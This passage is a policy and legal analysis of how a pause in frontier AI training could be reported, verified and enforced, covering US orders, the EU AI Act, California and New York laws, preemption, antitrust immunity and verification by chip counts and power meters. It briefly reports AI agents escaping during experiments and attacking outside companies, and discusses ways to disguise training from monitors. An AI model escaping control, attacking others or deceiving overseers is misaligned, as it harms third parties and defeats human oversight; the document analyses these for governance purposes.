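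The rule would also have required a company that had once reported a large run or cluster to confirm, for each of the next seven quarters, that it had nothing more to report. During a pause, these confirmations would have served as regular written statements of compliance. A company that planned to resume within six months would have had to say so. But one that resumed unexpectedly on January 16 could have waited until April 15 to report it, long enough for three runs on the example cluster.

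Rivals would not have seen the reported information, because the Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing it unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. The government could therefore have known that all five American frontier developers had stopped while each company remained unsure about the other four. Officials would have needed a way to confirm each company's pause to the others without revealing its technical secrets.

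President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Commerce had never finalized the quarterly reporting rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the survey power in place, so a later president could restore the reporting requirement without a new law as long as the Defense Production Act remains in force. The act also lets the government inspect a company's "premises or property" to obtain the information it needs.

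As of early December 2026, no general federal duty to report training runs appears to have replaced the order. Trump signed another AI order in June, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes its aims as faster innovation and better security. The June order directs agencies to assess how advanced models could help cyber attackers and defenders. Officials could use such assessments to learn when a model has become dangerous, but to check a pause they would also need a record of who is training the next one.

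### State and European thresholds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold after the federal government dropped it. The threshold determines which developers must follow the laws' safety rules, but crossing it doesn't require a company to announce a training run. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and does require notice.

| Rule | Threshold | Time on the example cluster | When officials hear of a run |
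|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, with the proposed rule | 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | Quarterly, including plans for six months (revoked) |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | Within two weeks of the company knowing it will cross the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | No duty to announce a run |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | No duty to announce a run |

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well ahead, so they usually know they will cross it before training ends. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* says the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute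 before starting a large run and give notice then. For a run that a company decides on suddenly, this rule brings notice much sooner than the American proposal would have.

The threshold is also out of date. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not promised to change it. A low threshold covers more developers that might overtake a paused leader, but it gives officials more models to watch. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study that found inadequate staffing and budget plans for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The study recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

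Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce the model's risks and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the European market. Its listed powers do not include stopping a training run. The Commission could argue that a halt is sometimes the only adequate way to reduce a risk, but the company would probably challenge that in court.

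The attacks on outside companies by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents may be the first test of these powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could open in December. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about what the act covers. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this applies to the experiments in which the agents escaped. If they are right, the exemption could also apply to much of the work that a pause is meant to stop.

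### Counting chips and hours

Someone checking a pause has to establish that companies are using their declared chips as they claim, that known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six mostly independent ways of doing this. Three use equipment in or around the chips, and three use whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people need little preparation. The technical ones could eventually work, but a determined cheat could get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems.

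An inventory of chips is the simplest place to start. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Their records and those of chip designers such as Nvidia would show roughly how many chips each developer should have. Inspectors could then count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that such inspections could begin immediately if companies or governments allowed access, but that most of the other methods it reviews need years of research first.

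The next step is to account for what the chips did. At the speed in the example, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A company with one million chips has 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it must account for more than 90 percent of them to rule out such a run. Over a year it has 8.76 billion chip-hours and must account for more than 99 percent. A longer pause needs more complete records because small unexplained amounts add up over time.

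Inspectors could test those records by repeating a sample of the declared work on computers that everyone trusts. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", since the computers would have to handle companies' most valuable secrets without leaking them. Cloud providers' bills are easier to obtain and would show whether a paused company had rented chips elsewhere. But Google both develops frontier models and runs a cloud business, so an outsider would have to check its records too.

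### Reading the power meter

Training produces a regular pattern in a data centre's electricity use. About once a second, the chips switch from heavy calculation to exchanging results, and their power use drops. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, has no such steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a test that tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The test needs only a meter on the building's supply that takes at least two readings a second, and it doesn't require trusting the operator.

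The test caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of simulated readings. It also raised a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute periods of mainly inference work. That would be about three false alarms a day, so an inspector has to combine readings over a longer time. With a day's readings and a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, the test caught 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise tested.

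In small experiments, the two most effective disguises also raised the compute needed to reach the same result, by 93 and 267 percent. If the same were true of frontier models, the 29-day run would take between 56 and 106 days.

These results are promising but come from a model of a data centre, not a real one. Some ordinary work, such as processing a large batch of requests, can have a similar rhythm and set off the alarm. The meter also cannot detect what kind of AI model a company is training. A slowdown like the AI Futures Project's limits how much compute goes to making models more capable, but safety research may involve training too, so the meter could not show whether a company was keeping to the limit.

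Sensors inside the chips give more detail, but the operator may be able to interfere with them. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rahman and Tajdari in which such readings identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy. When the operator disguised the hardest workloads, accuracy on them fell to between 43 and 87 percent. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) adds that an operator could report readings it never took.

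Separate equipment next to the chips might be safer, and Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for existing chips in under two years. They also suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips and restricting the data that passes between groups. Each group could still answer customers' questions, but the groups would be too poorly connected to train a large model together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking, but the design is only an outline so far.

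These papers mostly consider agreements between countries, where a government with its own intelligence service may be helping to cheat. A pause by five American companies would be easier to check, because a court could order the companies to hand over records and employees often move between them. Some of those who signed the July statement on pacing would presumably report a secret training run if the law protected them. Anthropic's outside evaluators could begin with interviews and chip counts while engineers work on better meters.

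### What inspectors could miss

Hidden chips are the main concern in a wider pause. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the others also belong to known companies, but the researchers estimate that around a million may remain unaccounted for. Those chips could be in many small legitimate data centres, in smuggled shipments or in a secret cluster. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't always reveal where they are.

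Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. In one test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The researchers measure size against Nvidia's H100 chip, whose peak speed is close to the 10^15 FLOP per second in the example.

| Chips at a hidden site | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Chance of finding the site |
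|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | About 8 years | Low, because it resembles an ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 289 days | Fairly good, but much lower if the owner conceals it |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | High, though concealment remains possible |

A hidden site with 10,000 chips could not reach 10^26 FLOP during a six-month pause, but one with 100,000 chips could reach it six times. A verification system therefore does not have to find every small cluster at first. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip estimate rests on a single study and that nobody knows much about how well a government could hide a larger site.

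A company could also split training across several small sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have as many chips as the example cluster, but each site uses only about 5 megawatts, which is below the level at which the satellite method worked. Slow connections between the sites would make training less efficient. The 2023 order counted only chips in a single data centre, while the 2024 proposal would have included machines at different sites if their connections were fast enough. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips themselves, because inspectors who follow a chip from the factory know where it is, whatever the size of the building.

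More efficient training methods weaken any fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP at the start of a pause would take a third of that a year later. The hidden site with 10,000 chips could then train it in 96 days instead of 289. Regulators can lower the threshold in response. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would start with a much lower one, prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which the example cluster reaches in seven hours. But a lower threshold would bring many more universities and small companies under inspection.

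A paused company could continue research that needs no large training run, such as testing new training methods on small models or using its existing models to design the next one. Using existing models this way is inference, so on a power meter it would look much like serving customers. If the company spent a six-month pause finding a way to train with half the compute, a run that would have taken 58 days would take 29, and the company would recover about a month of the delay. Evaluators who can read research plans and talk to staff have a better chance of noticing this research than people relying on meters, but they would need a rule that defines which research has to stop.

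### Reports without a power to stop

Under the 2023 order, a company that planned to train the most powerful model in the world only had to report the plan. Commerce could ask how the company would protect and test the model, but could not tell it to wait. European officials have more influence because they can keep the finished model off a large market, but the company could still sell it elsewhere or use it privately.

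Rivals can still use reports to help enforce a pause by threatening to resume training if one of them breaches it. In the two-firm game, that threat fails once the time left in the pause is less than twice the time the rival takes to detect a breach. If the rival waits three months for a quarterly report, a one-year pause becomes unstable halfway through. With a power meter that reveals training within a day, only the last two days are at risk.

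This works only if someone tells the rival, which the secrecy of the American reports would normally have prevented. The cheater must also have something to lose when the pause ends. A developer that never joined would have no reason to fear discovery, and the paused companies could respond only by resuming development.

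## State AI laws and federal preemption

No federal statute clearly lets officials halt a training run, but a state could try to pass a law that does. A state could also protect companies that coordinate a pause, because it can authorise conduct that federal antitrust law would otherwise forbid. California has the most leverage because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. But Congress can displace most such state laws through preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

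### What California and New York demand

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has four main duties:

- It publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follows it.
- It publishes a report on each new model by the day of release, with a summary of its risk assessments.
- It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
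- It reports a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

These provisions do not let officials stop a model. A company can release one without approval, and the law's penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million in computing, so the largest fine for one violation is less than 1 percent of that cost.

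SB 53 offers an indirect route to a pause. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework, so the state could enforce a promise in that framework to stop training after a failed test. Each company could make the promise without any agreement among rivals. The attorney general might also ask a court to enforce the promise under California's general law on unfair business practices, since SB 53 leaves other remedies in place. But a company can drop the promise if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

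The reporting duty may also not cover the kind of accident that would justify a pause. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, so the attack would count only if it met one of the other definitions, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. *The FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would count any loss of control.

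New York's legislature came closer to creating a power to stop the release of a dangerous model. In June 2025 it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have prohibited releasing frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the final version dropped the prohibition and copied much of California's SB 53.

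The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe some stricter terms than California's: companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and fines rise to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication, but this power hardly covers ordering a company to stop training. A bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) in May would require the office to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". A company that could not meet a standard would presumably have to wait until it could.

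### The fight over preemption

Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws in 2025. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That margin overstates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

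On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order that directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and make states that had them ineligible for some federal broadband money. An earlier draft had criticised SB 53, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, but the signed order singled out only a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

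An executive order alone cannot displace a state statute. The Constitution gives federal law priority over state law, but a president's policy has the force of law only if the Constitution or a statute authorizes the president to give it that force. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court said that the "priorities or preferences of federal officers" do not preempt state law. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

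Preemption is express when Congress states in a statute which state laws must give way. It is implied when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state regulation, when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when a state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. If Congress required developers to deliver a model to the Pentagon in March and California forbade them to finish it before June, California's law would give way even if Congress had not mentioned state laws.

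Federal agencies can also preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress gave them. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC denies the FTC has this authority. The executive order had asked for a statement about state laws that make models alter truthful answers. A law that halted training would not dictate a model's answers, so that theory, even if it succeeded, would probably not preempt a law requiring a pause.

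The administration has had some success against state AI laws without winning in court. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge ruled. A legislature considering a pause would have to expect a similar suit, and might abandon the pause even if its lawyers thought the state would win.

Only Congress can settle the matter for every state at once. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the preemption would last three years. During that time, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to language quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting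 Some State AI Regulations*. States could still regulate models after companies deployed them. The draft would therefore have kept states from banning training, but perhaps not from banning release.

The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill, on July 23. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. An order to stop training does not clearly fall under any of these, but a company could argue that inspections to check the pause were a form of auditing. If that argument succeeded, a state might be able to order a pause but not verify it.

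| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a state law halting training |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | The Senate removed it in July 2025 | Would probably have blocked it |
| Executive order | In force | None without a court ruling |
| FTC policy statement | Proposal | Doubtful legal force |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Would block it for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Might allow the halt but hinder inspections |

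Congress had passed no preemption statute by early December. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that such a statute will need support from both parties. This seems right, since the Democrats take over the House in January and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Some Republicans also oppose preemption, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who calls it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", in which a federal law would set a minimum and states could keep laws that protect people better. Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws.

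### How far one state's law can reach

Courts can strike down a state law even if Congress does nothing, because states may not burden interstate trade too heavily. States may not favour their own businesses over those from other states. Even a law that treats both alike is invalid under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes within the state so that buyers would know where the fruit came from. The grower would have had to build a packing plant for about $200,000, and the Supreme Court found Arizona's interest too slight to justify the expense.

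*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in very small pens, or from their offspring. Nearly all the pork sold there came from other states, whose farmers would have to pay for bigger pens. The Court still upheld the dismissal of the producers' lawsuit. It refused to strike down a state law merely for changing how people do business elsewhere, although most of the justices kept some version of the *Pike* test.

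A California ban on releasing dangerous models would be much like the pork law. It would apply equally to developers from California and Texas, and a company that disliked it could block users in California. Only about 12 percent of Americans live there, so the company could keep most of its American customers and continue training models.

A ban on training would do more to reduce the danger but would be harder to defend in court. Engineers in San Francisco can start a training run in a Texas data centre, and if California regulated the engineers, the company could move them. A judge might then ask how Californians had benefited if the company built the same model in Austin a few months later. The state could answer that a delay is worth having and that a catastrophe anywhere would hurt its residents. That argument would be much stronger if the other large developers were also covered, but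 California has little power over xAI, whose parent company, SpaceX, is based in Texas.

### A state-supervised pause

Companies that stopped because a state ordered them to would not need immunity from antitrust law. In *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court held that landlords who obeyed a city's rent controls had not made an agreement with one another. If a state permitted but did not require its companies to pause together, they would have to rely on state-action immunity, which shields private conduct from federal antitrust law when a state has authorised the conduct and actively supervises it.

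The state-action doctrine comes from a Californian programme that limited sales of the 1940 raisin crop to support the price. Growers could sell only 30 percent of their raisins freely, and the rest went into pools that kept them off the ordinary market. Growers had to petition and vote for the programme, and a state commission had to approve it. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to stop a state from doing this. The Court also rejected a challenge based on interstate commerce, even though at least 90 percent of California's raisins left the state and people across the country therefore bore the cost.

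That makes *Parker* an unusually close precedent for a coordinated pause, but later cases made the immunity harder to obtain. *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) requires a state to say clearly that it is replacing competition and to supervise the arrangement that replaces it. California had made wine producers set minimum resale prices, but no official checked whether those prices were reasonable, so the scheme did not qualify for immunity.

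In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board controlled by practising dentists had sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court refused the board antitrust immunity because no disinterested official had reviewed the dentists' actions. For such immunity to apply, a supervisor who does not compete in the market must examine the substance of a decision and have the power to veto or change it.

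A Californian statute written to meet these tests might work like this:

1. The legislature declares that state control will replace competition over the speed of frontier training whenever a model creates a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it.
2. Two or more developers propose a pause to a board of state employees who have no financial ties to AI companies.
3. The board hears evidence from the companies and their critics. Within 30 days it approves, changes or rejects the terms in a published decision.
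4. The pause lasts up to six months. The board can end it early and needs fresh evidence to renew it.
5. The companies give state inspectors their chip records and access to staff. A company that breaks the terms pays a fine of, for example, 10 percent of its annual revenue.

The statute would protect the companies best against a lawsuit like *Buist*. If the board actually carried out its duties, subscribers could not collect treble damages under the Sherman Act, and federal prosecutors could not treat the pause as a cartel. The companies would not have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose, as the Schiff–Banks bill would require, or wait for the president to start the process, as the Defense Production Act requires.

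Supervision would be difficult outside California. Its inspectors could not enter xAI's data centre in Tennessee without the company's permission or help from Tennessee authorities. California could make permission a condition of joining the pause, but xAI could decline to join. If the board approved a pause it could not verify, a court might also find the supervision inadequate and withdraw the immunity.

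The board would also need its own experts. The people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for its developer, and a board that accepted their tests without question would repeat the mistake in *Midcal*. The board also could not save time by treating its silence as approval. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers' joint rates took effect unless a state objected, and the Court held that the mere possibility of an objection was not active supervision.

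State-action immunity is also an interpretation of federal antitrust law, so it would not necessarily stop Texas from suing under its own statute, and it would have no effect in Europe. A hostile Justice Department could open an investigation anyway, as it did in 2019 after four carmakers made emissions promises to California. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the legislature copied that exception into a law governing the pause, the Pentagon could release any participating company by signing a contract that required it to deliver a new model before the pause ended.

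### A lawsuit and a building ban

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits are asking a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. On November 12, 2026, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They rely on California's existing laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

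The plaintiffs in *Buist* object to a slowdown, while Public Citizen objects that the companies have not slowed down. If the companies lost both cases, they could still comply with both rulings by stopping because a court ordered it, rather than because they agreed with each other to stop.

An injunction would cover all five American frontier developers, and a judge could punish violations as contempt of court. It will be hard to get, because since 2004 private plaintiffs suing under California's main unfair-practices law have had to show that they lost money or property. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling may help the nonprofits. It let a doctors' association meet this requirement by showing that it had diverted staff time to counter an insurer's policy.

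The nonprofits would then have to persuade a judge that building a product is unfair even though no statute forbids it. The companies can answer that California's legislature considered the same dangers in SB 53 and chose to require disclosure. A judge who sided with the nonprofits would still have to define the "most advanced" models and decide what would end the halt, without a regulator's technical staff.

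The lawsuit might survive a federal statute that preempted a state pause law. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws, and the June draft targeted laws that specifically regulate AI development. California's unfair-practices law applies to almost every business in the state. A court could still find that an order to halt training conflicted with Congress's intent, but the companies could not rely on the preemption clause alone.

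States and towns can also slow AI by blocking data centre construction. In 2026 New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on new data centres of 20 megawatts or more, leaving the final decision to Governor Hochul. The vote was 102 to 39 in the Assembly and 44 to 16 in the Senate, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). The city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted its own one-year moratorium in August 2025. Residents who support these measures mostly worry about electricity bills, water and noise, so a developer that brings its own power supply may satisfy them without making its models any safer.

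These moratoria have a fairly strong legal basis because states and towns have long controlled land use. In his executive order, Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on data centre infrastructure, except through general permitting reforms. SB 53 prevents Californian cities from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but a city can still reject a data centre because of its water use.

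A ban on new data centres does not affect chips already installed, and developers can build elsewhere. Suppose a company has one million chips and plans to add another million at a steady rate over a year, a quarter of them in places that then ban new data centres. If it cannot find other sites, it will take 16 months to reach two million chips instead of 12. It can keep training throughout, and the delay may disappear if it finds sites in Texas. A site just under New York's limit could hold nearly 20,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about five months.

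### One national rule or fifty possible brakes

A single federal rule would work much better for a training pause than separate state rules. It would cover Texas and Tennessee as well as California, so a company could not escape it by moving staff to another state. It would also give all developers the same start and end dates. Under state rules, a company that had met California's conditions for resuming could still have to wait until it met New York's.

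When several states can each halt AI development, the chance that one of them does so by mistake also rises. Suppose ten states could each halt a model nationwide, and each had a 5 percent chance of doing so over a false alarm. If their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken halt would be about 40 percent. In practice, California is probably the only state that could come close to a nationwide halt, and even its power is limited by how easily companies can move. Differences between state laws are a more serious problem for ordinary compliance than for a pause, and New York has already reduced them by copying California's definitions.

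The same reasoning favours state power when the danger is real and the federal government does nothing. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks the June draft is the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that its sweeping preemption would do more harm than the rest would do good. The draft would stop states from legislating for three years. At the current rate of doubling, the tasks that AI can finish would become about 500 times longer in that time. Congress could shorten the ban, or apply it only once a working federal regulator had the power to slow AI development.

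Trahan's floor would set a national minimum and preserve states' power to slow or halt AI development, but judges would have to decide which state laws were "more protective". A halt is not always the safer choice, and a company fighting a Californian pause could argue that its next model, like OpenAI's Astra, would be more trustworthy than the one already in use.

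## Proposals for a federal power to stop a model

Companies that stop because federal law requires it are not conspiring, and Congress can regulate developers in every state. In 2026, officials, companies and legislators proposed several ways of stopping dangerous models. These would apply differently to the earlier example of a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Suppose the model fails its test partway through a large training run, while one rival is training a similar model and another is already selling one.

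### The White House's improvised vetting

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for vetting advanced models. Before officials had put it into effect, the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, according to Competition Policy International's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The White House then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, said the result was "an almost complete moratorium on new releases".

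The government can impose export controls quickly, and Congress has exempted them from most of the usual court review of agency decisions. But they restrict who may receive a technology, so they would not directly stop a company from training a model in Texas. In the virus case, the White House could keep the model off the market while training continued. Export controls would affect the company's rivals only if officials also acted against them. By late June, the administration had lifted some of its controls on Anthropic but was still blocking Fable 5 without explaining why.

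This near-moratorium had ended by November, when OpenAI was introducing new models again. The September accord relies on companies' own controls and auditors, and vetting appears to be voluntary again, although a president could still use export controls or pressure to hold back a release.

### An industry body with federal oversight

On July 14, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. The securities industry has such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokers fund it, and those who deal with the public generally have to join. It can fine or expel them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of its rules.

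An AI body with similar powers could require companies to stop every similar model when one model fails a test. All three companies in the example would then have to stop. If membership were voluntary, the two rivals could leave instead.

Such a rule would restrict output, and competitors would probably help to write it. It could still survive an antitrust suit through implied immunity, which courts recognise when antitrust law would clash with another federal system of regulation. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused leading investment banks of jointly making buyers of popular new shares pay inflated commissions or promise to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court blocked the antitrust suit after considering four points:

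- The SEC had legal authority to supervise the conduct.
- It actually used that authority.
- Applying antitrust law as well could subject the banks to conflicting requirements.
- The conduct was central to what securities law regulates.

The Court assumed that the SEC disapproved of what the banks had allegedly done. It blocked the suit anyway because banks must cooperate to sell new shares, and the line between proper and improper cooperation is hard to draw. Juries across the country might draw it differently and deter banks from cooperation that the SEC allows. AI companies could make the same argument about the line between sharing test results and agreeing on a slower pace.

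Two older cases show how much the oversight matters. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their private telephone connections to a Texas dealer without telling him why. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and the exchange lost. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the exchange won even though its members charged fixed commissions, because the SEC had supervised the rates for years.

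To have implied immunity from antitrust law, an AI standards body would need a federal agency that could approve, change or cancel a pause, and that regularly did so. A body that the companies founded with only the president's encouragement would have no agency with that power over it. Judges are also reluctant to find implied immunity, and Congress can rule it out by stating that antitrust law still applies, as it did for telecommunications in 1996. An express exemption in the statute creating the body would be safer.

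The body might also be unable to enforce a pause by itself. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation probably cannot use that much government power unsupervised. An order to shut down a frontier developer's main project would raise the same objection.

### What Anthropic proposed in June and October

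Anthropic's June proposal is patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration. As Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

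The virus result would probably be enough to block release, but the proposal does not mention stopping training or require a rival to stop because of someone else's test. Similarly, after two crashes, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months while Airbus planes kept flying, which made sense because the fault was in Boeing's design. A dangerous AI ability is more likely to be shared, since rivals train similar models with similar amounts of compute.

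The draft bill that Politico published in October is narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe as large as the one SB 53 defines (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These categories do not include automated research, the danger most closely tied to the speed of AI progress.

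Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue an order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available.

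In the virus scenario, Commerce would need to build a separate case against each of the three companies. The easiest case would be against the company that already sells its model. The other two could argue that their models can't be misused because no one has access to them.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals the company had advocated since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws after the criticism.

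### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The main safety bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill uses the same figures as Anthropic's draft, but lets the secretary of commerce act before going to court. The secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use in five steps:

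1. If a company's licensed auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it tells the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the company receives it. The company first gets a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. The company has 10 days to request a hearing at the department, which must reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
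4. The secretary can extend the stop by making a written finding and issuing a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding.
5. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order normally stays in force during the case.

One provisional and one final order could therefore halt training for up to 135 days. During the first 45 days, the company could bring only constitutional claims in court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. Ignoring an order throughout the 29-day training run in the compute example would cost up to $290 million, about twice the price of the computing.

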